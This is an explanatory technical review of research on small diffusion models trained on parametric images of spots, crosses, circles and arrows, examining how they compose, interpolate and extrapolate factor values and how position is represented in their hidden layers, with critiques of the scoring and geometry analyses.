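# Factorized representations, interpolation and extrapolation in diffusion models trained on simple parametric images

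## The task: drawing an image from a few numbers

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The best-known diffusion models turn written descriptions into pictures, and they can draw things that probably never appeared together in training, such as an astronaut riding a horse on the moon. The limits of this ability are hard to establish because the training sets are too large and varied for anyone to say which combinations they lack. Some researchers therefore train small diffusion models on images that a few numbers describe completely. They leave some values or combinations of values out of training, then ask the model to generate images with them.

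A factor is one of the independently varying numbers or labels that determine such an image, for example the horizontal or vertical position of a spot, the radius of a circle, or the angle of an arrow. The condition is the set of factor values that specifies which image the model should draw. In *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on images of a single blurred spot, and on a related cross-shaped image, and concluded that "models compose well but interpolate poorly". In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on circles and arrows and measured interpolation accuracies between 97% and 100%. Whether the two results conflict depends on what each group drew, what it left out of training and how it scored the output.

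### How a conditional diffusion model works

Both groups follow the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out. Training takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a time step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (1,000 in the original), and draws a noise image $\epsilon$, one independent random number per pixel from a standard normal distribution. It then mixes the two:

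$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 on a fixed schedule. Under the schedule of Ho and colleagues, which Sethi and colleagues also use, the clean image has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500, and the noise has a weight of 0.96. At step 1,000 the clean image's weight is about 0.006, so practically only noise remains.

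The network receives the noised image $x_t$, the time step $t$ and the condition $c$, and it outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta$ of the noise in the mixture. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average squared error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

(Liang and colleagues print $x_0$ inside $\epsilon_\theta$, evidently a slip for $x_t$: a clean image contains no noise to predict.)

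To draw a new image, the program starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards. At each step the network estimates the noise, and the program subtracts a fraction of the estimate, rescales, and adds a little fresh noise $z$ everywhere but at the last step:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

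Here $\alpha_t$ is the single-step coefficient whose running product is $\bar\alpha_t$, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much new noise is added. The condition is the same at every step.

At high noise levels, the mixture holds almost no trace of where the spot was, so the network can reduce its error at those levels only by using the condition. The loss averages over training images only, so it doesn't constrain what the network draws for a condition left out of training. Two networks with the same training error could draw entirely different images for that condition. What each one draws depends on its architecture, the training data and how the condition enters the network.

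That last choice differs between the two groups. Before the network uses a condition, the program turns it into a vector called an embedding. Liang and colleagues use a fixed formula to compute positional encodings of the time step, x and y, and join them end to end. They pass the result into every block of a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in three stages and then enlarges it again. Sethi and colleagues use a transformer with about 22 million parameters. It cuts the image into small patches and processes them together with extra vectors for the condition. A small network learns to compute these vectors from the raw numbers.

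### Spots, stripes and crosses

The images of Liang and colleagues are greyscale, 32 × 32 pixels, with 0 for black and 255 for white. The basic image is a Gaussian bump, a dark blurred spot on a white ground. Its building blocks are two stripes. A stripe is a blurred line that fixes one coordinate and leaves the other open. For a centre $(\mu_x, \mu_y)$ and spreads $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, the darkness $g$ of the vertical stripe depends on x alone and the darkness $h$ of the horizontal stripe on y alone:

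$$g(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu_x)^2}{4\sigma_x^2}\right), \qquad h(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu_y)^2}{4\sigma_y^2}\right)$$

Each is 1 on the stripe's centre line and falls towards 0 on either side. The bump is the product of the two, so the pixel at $(x, y)$ has the brightness

$$v^{\text{bump}}_{(x,y)} = 255\,\big(1 - g(x)\,h(y)\big)$$

Adding the two stripes instead, each at half strength, gives the sum of stripes, a cross centred at the same point:

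$$v^{\text{SOS}}_{(x,y)} = 255\left(1 - \frac{g(x) + h(y)}{2}\right)$$

With both spreads at 1, the value in most of the experiments, the formulas give these brightnesses:

| Pixel, relative to the centre | Bump | Sum of stripes |
|---|---|---|
| the centre itself | 0 | 0 |
| 1 right | 56 | 28 |
| 1 right, 1 down | 100 | 56 |
| 2 right | 161 | 81 |
| 3 right | 228 | 114 |
| 5 right | 255 | 127 |
| 5 right, 5 down | 255 | 255 |

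The spot has faded into the background five pixels out. The arms of the cross, by contrast, run across the whole canvas in middle grey, and only their crossing is black. A cross therefore displays each coordinate in a line of its own, whereas a spot displays both coordinates in one small patch. (The 4 in the denominators, where the usual Gaussian curve has a 2, makes the spot about 1.4 times as wide as σ alone would suggest.)

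A bump's centre can lie between whole pixels. A bump centred at x = 16 gives the pixels at 15, 16 and 17 on its central row the values 56, 0 and 56. Moving the centre to 16.3 changes them to 88, 6 and 29, so the shading shows shifts smaller than a pixel. Liang and colleagues place centres at a regular spacing $d$, by default 0.1 pixels. This gives 320 positions along each side and 320 × 320 = 102,400 images in the full dataset. A spacing of 1 gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 images.

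### Three ways for a request to be new

Suppose training covers the x values 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the y values 1 to 4, but leaves out some of the pairs. In the grid below, T marks each training pair. Row y = 1 is at the top, as in the images.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 5 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 1** | T | T | I | C | C | E |
| **y = 2** | T | T | I | C | C | E |
| **y = 3** | T | T | I | T | T | E |
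| **y = 4** | T | T | I | T | T | E |

The C cells test composition. The pair (5, 1) does not occur in training, but x = 5 occurs with other y values and y = 1 with other x values. The I cells test interpolation, because no training image has x = 3, though 2 and 4 both occur. The E cells test extrapolation, because x = 6 is larger than any x in training.

"Between" and "beyond" refer here to factor values, not places on the canvas. The C cells fill a corner of the trained area, where no training spots appeared. Drawing a spot there tests composition, because every x and every y occurs somewhere in training, though it looks like extrapolation because the spot is near the edge and has trained neighbours on only two sides. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) use both a square hole in the middle of the data and an equal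 area in a corner, and make the same point about each. A missing vertical band through the middle of the canvas tests interpolation, because it removes x values altogether. For size, a circle of radius 25 fits comfortably on the canvas of Sethi and colleagues but is still an extrapolation if training stopped at radius 20.

The literature has not always distinguished between interpolation, extrapolation and composition. In an early workshop paper, *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024) cut a hole in the middle of the data, found that the model filled it fairly well, and suggested all three as possible explanations. Sethi and colleagues use the term "compositional interpolation" for composition in the sense above.

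A central hole has trained spots on every side, so a model that stored positions as a single two-dimensional map, without separate x and y, could in principle fill the hole by interpolating between them. A correct spot there is therefore weaker evidence of composition than a correct spot in a missing corner, which has trained spots on only two sides, so the model would have to extend the map past its edge.

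### What separate factors could save

Composition is of practical interest because $K$ factors with $N$ values each have $N^K$ combinations but only $KN$ single values. Two coordinates with 32 values each have 1,024 combinations and 64 single values, and a third factor with 32 values would raise these to 32,768 and 96. At the default spacing of 0.1, the two coordinates have 102,400 combinations and 640 single values.

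Liang and colleagues connect the two counts with two kinds of internal activity. A coupled representation encodes combinations of factors jointly, and a model that relied on one would need something like $N^K$ training images. A factorized representation gives each factor its own directions, unaffected by the other factors, so a model that used one might need "as few as KN" images. But this count only measures what there is to learn, and a given set of images may not teach it. For example, thirty-two spots along the diagonal, at (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, contain every x and every y, but x and y always change together, so nothing in the images shows that they are separate factors. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks can learn from so few images, and which images they need.

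### Scoring

Because the correct image is known exactly, a short program can mark the output. Liang and colleagues generate 1,024 images, one for each point on a 32 × 32 grid of requested centres, and take the darkest pixel $(\hat\mu_x, \hat\mu_y)$ as the centre that the model drew. Accuracy is the share of images in which this pixel lies within one pixel of the target in both directions:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{i=1}^{1024} \mathbf{1}\big(|\mu_x^i-\hat\mu_x^i|<1\big)\cdot\mathbf{1}\big(|\mu_y^i-\hat\mu_y^i|<1\big)$$

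The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Dropping one of the two terms gives a separate accuracy for x or y, so an experimenter can tell when a model places the spot correctly in one direction but not the other. At most two columns and two rows can satisfy the rule, so a pixel picked at random would pass with a probability of at most 4 in 1,024. The rule does not measure the spot's width or shading.

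If an image contains no spot, or more than one, the program falls back on the image's centroid, or average position. In a blank image, the centroid is the middle of the canvas, which is also the middle of a central held-out square. A failed image can therefore count as a success when the requested centre is nearby.

The centroid could pass for many failed images when the hole is small. The smaller hole in the workshop paper removed about 3.5% of the data, a square roughly 6 pixels wide. If the model drew nothing for any request in that hole, the centroid would still pass for requests within one pixel of the middle in each direction, which is 4 of the 36 square pixels, or 11%. Even more failures could pass if the model drew several spots at once, which is a realistic possibility. In their 2025 experiments, with image-drawing networks that were not diffusion models, Liang and colleagues regularly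 got multiple spots for requests inside the held-out region, lined up with the requested x or the requested y. Four such spots might appear around a central hole, two at the requested x, above and below, and two at the requested y, left and right, all equally far from the middle lines of the canvas. If dark pixels carry the weight, their centroid lies halfway between the requested centre and the middle of the canvas. It would pass for requests up to two pixels from the middle in each direction, which is 16 of the 36 square pixels, or 44%. In a hole containing a fifth of all centres, the size that Liang and colleagues use in one of their 2024 experiments, the same four-spot failure would pass for about 8% of requests.

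These are ceilings for an extreme case, and the evaluation appendix doesn't report how often the program used the fallback. The fallback can raise scores in a small central hole, but it hardly affects a large one and doesn't help in a corner, far from the middle. Comparisons between central and corner holes should allow for this bias. A finding of low accuracy in a central region still holds, because the fallback could only have raised the score.

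### The later test bed: circles and arrows

Sethi and colleagues call their set-up the Visual Generative Lab. Its colour images are 64 × 64 pixels and vary in six factors: size, position, rotation, count, shape and colour. In the single-factor experiments, each model trains on 10,000 images. The size images show circles with the 16 whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. In the position images, the circle centres form a 32 × 32 grid that extends 18 pixels from the middle of the canvas in each direction. The rotation images show an asymmetric arrow at every whole degree from 45° to 315°. Interpolation tests use values midway between neighbouring training values, such as a radius of 12.5 pixels.

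Each factor has its own rule for success. A circle has the right size if the area it shares with a correct circle is at least 90% of the total area the two cover. Its position is right if its centroid lies within 2 pixels of the target. An arrow must point within 5° of the requested angle, and a count must be exact.

The study also scores a nearest-training rule, which returns the closest trained value for every request and so represents a model that has learned nothing between or beyond its examples. The rule scores 7.1% for size, 11.2% for rotation and zero for position on extrapolation, but about 70% for size and 100% for position and rotation on interpolation. Its interpolation scores are higher because the trained values are closely spaced. Trained positions are 1.16 pixels apart, so the midpoint of a grid square is about 0.8 pixels from the nearest trained centre, well inside the 2-pixel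 tolerance. A request midway between two whole degrees is only half a degree from a trained angle.

For pairs of factors, Sethi and colleagues vary coverage, which is the share of possible combinations that appears in training. They make sure that each value of each factor appears at least once, because otherwise some tests of composition would be tests of interpolation or extrapolation.

### Toy images before 2024

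Tests of this kind are older than diffusion models. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) describes a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and redraws the image from it. The training subset covered the full range of every factor but left out certain combinations, as in today's composition tests.

Two years later Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018), in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, studied a minimal version of the drawing task. Given x and y, a network had to light one pixel on a 64 × 64 canvas. The researchers split the 3,136 possible positions in two ways, holding out either a random fifth or one whole quadrant. The best ordinary convolutional network reached 86% accuracy on the random split and almost zero on the quadrant split. Both splits test composition, since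 the three remaining quadrants contain every x and every y, but the quadrant split also removes close neighbours from the training data. Liu and colleagues traced the failure to convolution itself, which applies the same small filter everywhere, with no direct information about its position on the canvas. When they added two input channels with each pixel's coordinates, a network of about 7,500 parameters solved both splits perfectly after 10 to 20 seconds of training. A network can therefore fail to compose because of its architecture, even when the data contain everything it needs.

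*Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (Watters, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) built the same remedy into a variational autoencoder and reported better generalization to held-out regions. It also reported that, with a standard decoder, the code for position tended to break into disconnected pieces as the objects got smaller. The researchers attributed this to small objects in neighbouring positions sharing fewer pixels, which weakens the pressure to give them similar codes.

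Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, approached the question using ideas from cognitive psychology. They trained unconditional models on a restricted set of images, then measured which factor values appeared in the samples. In one dataset, each image showed a multicoloured disc that varied in four factors (size, x, y and the share of red), giving about 2,000 combinations. Models trained on 10 or 20 of these combinations reproduced them almost exactly and generated no new ones, while models trained on around 100 generated many new ones.

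The results for single factors anticipate the later dispute about interpolation. Models trained on discs that were either 30% or 40% red most often produced discs that were 35% red, a value absent from the training images. When the models were trained on 30% and 90%, their outputs stayed in two separate groups, so whether they filled a gap depended on its width.

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) has separate test splits for composition, interpolation and extrapolation on three standard image collections, but it tests networks that estimate factor values from images, not networks that draw. For diffusion models, Liang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Okawa and colleagues, who trained small models on synthetic images and found that the ability to compose emerges multiplicatively. That study did not analyse the models' internal representations.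 Liang and colleagues chose the task of drawing a single spot from its two coordinates partly because it is simple enough to make those representations possible to inspect.

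## How position is represented inside the network

While a trained network draws a spot, each of its layers holds a list of numbers, one per unit. The list for one image is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so spots at 1,024 positions give 1,024 points. If the layer encodes position in an orderly way, spots that are close on the canvas give points that are close in this space, and the points form a surface. Liang and colleagues used the surface's shape to determine whether the network represents x and y separately. In their workshop paper, they had suspected that it might not fully do so, because the network seemed to learn the two coordinates together.

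### Why the canvas had to wrap around

The simplest surface is a flat sheet with x along one side and y along the other. Such a sheet cannot show whether the network encodes x and y separately or in a single two-dimensional map of the canvas, because both produce the same sheet with the same distances between points. Separate codes produce it because each code is a line, and the product of two lines is a plane.

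Liang and colleagues therefore joined the left edge of each image to the right edge, and the top to the bottom. A spot that moves off one edge reappears at the opposite edge, so x and y each vary around a circle. Two independent circles form a torus, which can be embedded in the network's activation space in more than one way.

Let x and y be angles, with 360° for the full 32 pixels. If each factor has a circle of its own in its own pair of dimensions, the result is a Clifford torus:

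$$(\cos x,\ \sin x,\ \cos y,\ \sin y)$$

The first two numbers depend on x alone and the last two on y alone. The ordinary torus, the surface of a doughnut, needs only three dimensions. If the middle of the tube lies at a distance $R$ from the centre of the hole, and the tube has radius $r$, its points are

$$\big((R + r\cos y)\cos x,\ (R + r\cos y)\sin x,\ r\sin y\big)$$

Here y appears in all three coordinates, and the size of the x circle depends on y. Liang and colleagues use this as their example of a coupled code.

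Suppose $R = 2$ and $r = 1$, and move a spot by 8 pixels, a quarter of the way round. The distance between the old and new points is:

| Move | Clifford torus | Ordinary torus |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels in x, with y = 0° (outer rim) | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 8 pixels in x, with y = 180° (inner rim) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 8 pixels in y, at any x | 1.41 | 1.41 |

On the ordinary torus the same horizontal shift is three times as long at the outer rim as at the inner one. On the Clifford torus it has the same length everywhere, because the squared distance is a sum of one term for each factor:

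$$d^2 = 2(1-\cos\Delta x) + 2(1-\cos\Delta y)$$

The two surfaces also differ in how their rings are oriented. When x is fixed and y runs through all its values, the points trace a ring. On the Clifford torus, these y rings lie in parallel planes. On the doughnut, the plane of the y ring rotates about the doughnut's central axis as x changes.

Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, devised tests based on this difference. They trained a network of 100 units to remember the angles of two lines shown one after the other, and found that its activity resembled a Clifford torus. Liang and colleagues borrowed these tests.

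### Reading out one layer

Liang and colleagues recorded the output of layer 4 of their U-Net at the last denoising step, for a 32 × 32 grid of requested positions. They report that other steps look similar. They did not use the bottleneck, the narrowest part of the network, because its signals were weak in most experiments, which they attribute to the skip connections that carry activity directly from the shrinking half of the network to the enlarging half.

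They first used persistent homology to check whether the cloud is a torus. The method can be pictured as growing a ball around every point. The balls start out separate, then merge into larger pieces, form loops, enclose cavities and finally fill everything in. Features that last over a wide range of ball sizes count as part of the shape, and those that vanish at once count as noise. A torus has one connected piece, two loops and one cavity, and the trained network's activity showed this pattern.

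Both kinds of torus give these counts, so the method cannot tell a factorized code from a coupled one. The counts also do not prove that a surface is a torus. Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025) show in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* that a sphere with two circles attached also has one piece, two loops and one cavity. They distinguish the two shapes by cup-length, which records how the loops combine. This confusion is unlikely for the diffusion model, because the spot positions form a torus by construction and a second measurement shows the two rings directly.

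That measurement is principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the cloud varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th direction, the participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio counts dimensions, giving little weight to weak ones. A Clifford torus has four equal variances, so its ratio is exactly 4. The doughnut in the example above has a ratio of 2.4, and no doughnut can exceed 3. In the diffusion model, the ratio first rose during training, then fell, and settled at around 7 after 200 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Unequal dimensions can also produce a ratio of about 7. For example, four directions with variance 1 and six with variance 0.25 would give 6.9.

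Four directions stood out by the end of training. Components 1 and 3 formed one ring when plotted against each other, and components 2 and 4 formed the other. Two rings in separate pairs of dimensions require four dimensions, and a doughnut has only three, so Liang and colleagues concluded that the network had learned the four-dimensional kind of torus, with some further structure reflected in the extra dimensions.

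### What the rings showed

The orthogonality and parallelism tests concern that further structure. For each of the 32 values of x, Liang and colleagues computed the top two principal components of the 32 points with that x, one point for each y. These two directions define the plane of one y ring. Doing the same for each value of y gives 32 planes of x rings.

The orthogonality test measures the angles between the components of two planes. Angles alone can mislead, because a circle has no preferred axes: two identical planes can yield components at any angle to each other. Cueva and colleagues found just such a spread of angles between planes that were in fact nearly parallel. The parallelism test avoids the problem by projecting a component $h$ of one ring onto the plane of another and measuring what is lost:

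$$r = \lVert h - PP^{\mathsf T}h\rVert^2$$

Here $P$ contains the two directions of the second plane. The residual $r$ is 0 if the two planes are parallel and 1 if they are orthogonal.

| Planes compared | Clifford torus | Ordinary torus | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| an x ring and a y ring | orthogonal | share one direction | mostly orthogonal |
| y rings at two values of x | parallel | share one direction | almost orthogonal |
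| x rings at two values of y | parallel | parallel | almost orthogonal |

The model resembles a Clifford torus in the first row but matches neither torus in the other two. Its planes are almost orthogonal where those of a Clifford torus are parallel. Liang and colleagues conclude that the network represents different values of x, as well as x and y, in nearly orthogonal directions. They call this code hyper-factorized. In their view, the network represents positions more like categories than points on a continuous scale, although neighbouring categories overlap. In a master's thesis on the same work, Liang (2024) calls the result a "semi-continuous" manifold.

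If x and y have separate directions, the network should be able to combine an x and a y from its training data even if the two never appeared together. But if each x is close to a category of its own, training on some values helps little with values that were left out. The network should therefore compose well and interpolate poorly, and Liang and colleagues report this pattern in their tests of the generated images.

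Liang and colleagues studied the geometry of the representation and the model's behaviour on different images. They measured the rings on spots with wrapped edges, and ran their main test of interpolation on crosses without wrapped edges. They expect similar codes in all versions of the task.

### How orthogonal is "almost orthogonal"?

The claim about different values of x rests on Liang and colleagues' observation that the model's results for two values of x closely resemble those of the ordinary torus for x against y. But two planes in three dimensions can never be completely orthogonal, because they always share at least one direction. On the ordinary torus, the planes of an x ring and a y ring share one direction and are orthogonal in the other, so the residual averages 0.5. If the model's residuals are similar, the planes for two values of x overlap by about half, midway between parallel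 and orthogonal.

The participation ratio is also hard to reconcile with planes that are all mutually orthogonal. Thirty-two such planes would fill 64 dimensions, but the model's activity has an effective dimension of about 7 by this measure. The activity could still span more than 7 dimensions, because weak directions hardly affect the ratio.

A y ring is the activity at one x as y changes. If the rings at two values of x lie in different planes, the directions that encode y depend on x, which they should not do in a factorized code. Treating values as categories is not enough to produce the non-parallel rings in the table. Suppose each value of x and each value of y had its own direction, with every x at right angles to the others, and the activity were the sum of the two. Going from one y to another would add the same vector at every x, so the y rings would be parallel. Some interaction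 between x and y would produce the result in the table.

The original interpretation could still be correct, because the tests keep only two components per ring. If the code for y used several dimensions of similar strength, the top two could differ by chance from one x to the next, and the planes would look different even though the network encoded y along the same directions at every x. Comparing more components per ring would show whether this happened.

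### A coupled code with similar results

Another candidate besides the two ideal tori is a code in which each unit responds to spots in one patch of the wrapped canvas, most strongly at the centre and falling off as a Gaussian in every direction. This code is coupled, because each unit responds to a combination of x and y. It is also a natural code for a convolutional layer, whose units are arranged as an image.

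The tests can be worked out exactly for such a code. The width of the patches is the only free choice, and a standard deviation of 5.3 pixels gives a participation ratio of 7:

| Measurement | Coupled patch code | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the surface | torus | torus |
| Participation ratio | 7.0 | around 7 |
| Four strongest components | two rings, with 72% of the variance | two rings |
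| x ring against y ring | average residual 0.92 | mostly orthogonal |
| y rings at two values of x | average residual 0.59 | similar to the ordinary torus for x against y, which averages 0.5 |

The patch code fits the published description closely, although it has no separate parts for x and y. Its four strongest components form a Clifford torus because the broadest patterns in a set of shifted blurred spots are simple waves, two running across the canvas and two running down it. The same tests give similar results when applied directly to the pixels of the training spots. The planes of an x ring and a y ring meet at angles of 73° and 90°, and the y rings for two x values at least four pixels apart are at 82° or more to each other. But the participation ratio of the pixels is about 80, so layer 4 could hold a blurred copy of the image but not an exact one.

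None of this shows that the network uses a patch code. The full distributions of angles and residuals might rule it out, but Liang and colleagues compared their measurements only with the two ideal tori. Running the same tests on blurred images would be a useful control. Without that control, the geometry only weakly supports the claim that the network separates x from y, and the claim depends mainly on what the network generates when some combinations of x and y are left out of training.

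### What the network receives from outside

The geometry of layer 4 could come from either of the network's two sources of information about position. One is the condition, which encodes x and y separately with sines and cosines and places the two codes side by side in the embedding. The directions for x and y are therefore already orthogonal in the input, and orthogonal planes deeper in the network may show only that it preserved this separation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this in their summary, which limits the finding to networks with "factorized, continuous conditional inputs".

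The condition alone does not explain the lack of parallel planes, because in the joined code a change in y has the same effect at every x. The lack must arise inside the network or come from the image. Liang and colleagues also describe the wrapping as a change to the images and mention no matching change to the encoding. If the encoding stayed the same, the codes for the left and right edges do not meet, and the network could learn only from the images that the edges join. At the last denoising step, the network's input already shows an almost finished spot, so activity recorded then may reflect the visible spot as much as the requested coordinates.

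In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested networks that receive no such help. They ran five small random processes and merged their outputs at each step into one of 432 symbols. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol. Nothing in a symbol such as "347" shows that it combines five outputs. A coupled code for the hidden states of the five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, and 135 of them would be needed to capture 95% of the variance. A factorized code would vary in only 10. During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations fell to about 10.

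Networks can therefore learn factors that the input does not label, and this one did so even though it had room for more dimensions. Shai and colleagues also found that the networks tended to learn a factorized code early in training, even when the processes were not fully independent and the code made predictions worse. Their result makes it plausible that a diffusion model would do something similar, but predicting symbols is a different task from generating images, and the spot experiments gave the model the labels.

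The inputs to Cueva and colleagues' network also gave it less help, because both lines reached it through the same 32 input units. The network passed all the tests for a Clifford torus, with residuals near 0 for rings of the same kind, so a trained network can meet the standard that the diffusion model missed. It had to output the sine and cosine of each angle, which may have helped because these are the coordinates of a Clifford torus. But Cueva and colleagues got similar results with a different output code, so the output format cannot be the whole explanation.

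Results from one layer are also weak evidence about later layers. In 2025 experiments with other image-generating networks, Liang and colleagues found that fully separate codes for x and y at the input became mixed in later layers.

### Does composition need orthogonal codes?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a mathematical answer for networks that recognize images. A separate linear classifier reads each factor from the network's output vector. The classifiers are trained on some combinations of factor values and must then be right on all of them, and their predictions must stay the same if they are trained on a different permitted set. For factors with two values each, Uselis and colleagues prove that the vector must then be a sum of one part per factor, and that the change caused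 by one factor must be orthogonal to the change caused by any other.

The theorem doesn't restrict the angles between values of the same factor, so composition neither requires orthogonal values of x nor is prevented by them. The sum form matters for the spot experiments because it implies that a change in y has the same effect at every x, which is the parallelism that Liang and colleagues failed to find. If the rings really lie in different planes, the diffusion model doesn't have the form that the theorem requires of a recognition network. But the theorem doesn't cover networks that generate images, so this would not prove that the model cannot compose.

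Uselis and colleagues also measured the vectors of large pretrained image-recognition networks from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Modelling each vector as a sum of one part per factor explained 40% to 60% of the variance, against 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average similarity between directions, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means parallel, was 0.53 to 0.55 within a factor and 0.09 to 0.12 between factors. In an untrained network, the similarity between factors was 0.32. Networks whose vectors fit the sum model better were also more accurate on unseen combinations. Factors in these networks are therefore nearly orthogonal to each other, but the values of one factor stay in related directions, which they would not do in a hyper-factorized code.

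*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) reports a comparable measurement inside SDXL, a large text-to-image diffusion model. It used 24 prompts in four categories (animals, art styles, foods and accessories) and recorded how much each prompt shifted the hidden activity. The average cosine between two shifts, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones, was 0.41 to 0.47 within a category and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories. The categories are therefore only partly separate.

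The within-category figure was 1.4 to 1.6 times the between-category figure in the hidden layers and 1.42 times in the output pixels. Much of the separation is therefore already present in the output images, which again shows why image geometry is a useful control. Bradley found the strongest separation at high noise levels and near the U-Net's bottleneck. Liang and colleagues did not examine the bottleneck, and their recordings come from the last denoising step. Bradley also proves that this kind of orthogonality is necessary but not sufficient for one form of compositional structure.

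### Changing the code instead of measuring it

Liang and colleagues observed a geometry and a pattern of behaviour in similar models, but did not alter the geometry to see whether the behaviour would change. Two later studies intervene more directly, though neither alters the angles between hidden codes.

Bradley trained diffusion models on computer-drawn scenes with one to three objects, then asked them to generate more objects at specified locations. A model that was given the location of only one object per training image could handle no more than two. Bradley then rebuilt the network so that each part of the image depended only on nearby pixels and nearby requested locations. With the same training data and type of conditioning, the rebuilt model could handle up to nine. This is causal evidence that limiting which inputs affect which pixels can help a model compose, but it doesn't show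 whether orthogonal codes would do the same.

In Sethi and colleagues' standard set-up, the learned embedding of the requested value follows a smooth, nearly one-directional path as the radius grows. In one variant, they replaced the number with a sentence containing it, encoded by CLIP's text encoder. The model still drew every trained size correctly, but its accuracy on sizes between the trained ones fell from 96.8% to 13.3%, far below the nearest-training rule's score of about 70%. For rotation, accuracy between trained angles fell from 100% to 60.9%.

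This is the most direct support for the idea that category-like codes harm interpolation, since sentences about radius 12 and radius 13 need not have embeddings in numerical order. However, it comes from a single training run per factor, and text embeddings differ from numbers in more than their order. A code can also allow interpolation without following a straight path. Rotary embeddings, which also use sines and cosines at several frequencies, gave 95.3% accuracy on sizes between the trained ones. The sinusoidal condition that Liang and colleagues use is therefore unlikely to explain poor interpolation on its own, at least where trained values are closely spaced.

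## How the representation forms and how much the data must overlap

The torus in layer 4 comes from a fully trained network. In their workshop paper, Liang and colleagues followed the same layer from the start of training, on a canvas without wrapped edges. They trained each model for 320,000 steps. Every 6,400 steps, they generated 500 images, recorded layer 4 for each one and plotted the recordings with UMAP, a program that reduces many dimensions to a few (here three) while keeping neighbouring points together as far as possible.

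### From no bump to a correct bump

The models all went through the same three phases:

| Phase | Activity in layer 4 | Images |
|---|---|---|
| A | no structure | no bump or several bumps, at times a single misplaced one |
| B | a roughly two-dimensional sheet, with positions in disorder | mostly one bump in the wrong place |
| C | an ordered two-dimensional sheet | one bump in the right place |

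The network thus seems to learn that an image contains exactly one bump before it learns where to put it. During phase B, the bumps gradually moved closer to their targets.

To measure order in the sheet, Liang and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted x and y from the three UMAP coordinates. The fit improved as the images became more accurate, and they concluded that a good representation is key to good performance. If the recordings come from the last denoising step, as in the later paper, they mostly reflect the visible spot, and part of this link could be automatic. A model that drew its spots in the wrong places would then have a sheet perfectly ordered by drawn position, but it would look disordered because the researchers coloured the points by requested position. Colouring them by drawn position would show whether this happened.

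UMAP pictures can also mislead. Tong (2025), in *Manifold Percolation*, followed a generative model whose samples looked as good in UMAP at epoch 300 as at epoch 100. A direct measure of their spread showed that by epoch 300 they had shrunk into a smaller region than the real data occupy. UMAP evens out differences in density and can draw widely scattered noise as a tight clump, so the pictures of phase A are weak evidence of the true shape of the activity. The rise and fall of the participation ratio, which doesn't depend on UMAP, is better evidence that the geometry changes during training.

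### Finer grids speed up learning

Liang and colleagues varied the spacing between bump centres from 0.1 to 1.0 pixels, with the bump width σ fixed at 1. Every model trained for the same number of steps. The coarsest grid had about a hundredth as many images as the finest, so a model trained on it processed each image about a hundred times as often. Even so, models trained on finer grids formed the ordered sheet sooner. Those trained on coarser grids could also form it, but needed more training.

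The 500 test requests used positions from the training data, so a model could have passed by memorizing its images. Memorization should have favoured the coarser grid, because 1,024 images should be easier to memorize than 102,400. The finer grid's advantage therefore suggests that the network uses what neighbouring images have in common.

The workshop paper reports the best of three training runs at each setting. Some runs never produced an ordered sheet, and this happened more often on coarse grids. The results therefore show what a network can learn from each grid, and a typical run may do worse.

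### When x and y have different spacing

If finer spacing speeds up learning, a network that learns x and y separately might learn the more finely spaced coordinate first. To test this, Liang and colleagues spaced x at 0.1 pixels and y at 1.0, which gives 320 × 32 = 10,240 images. In a less uneven version, they spaced y at 0.5, which gives 20,480.

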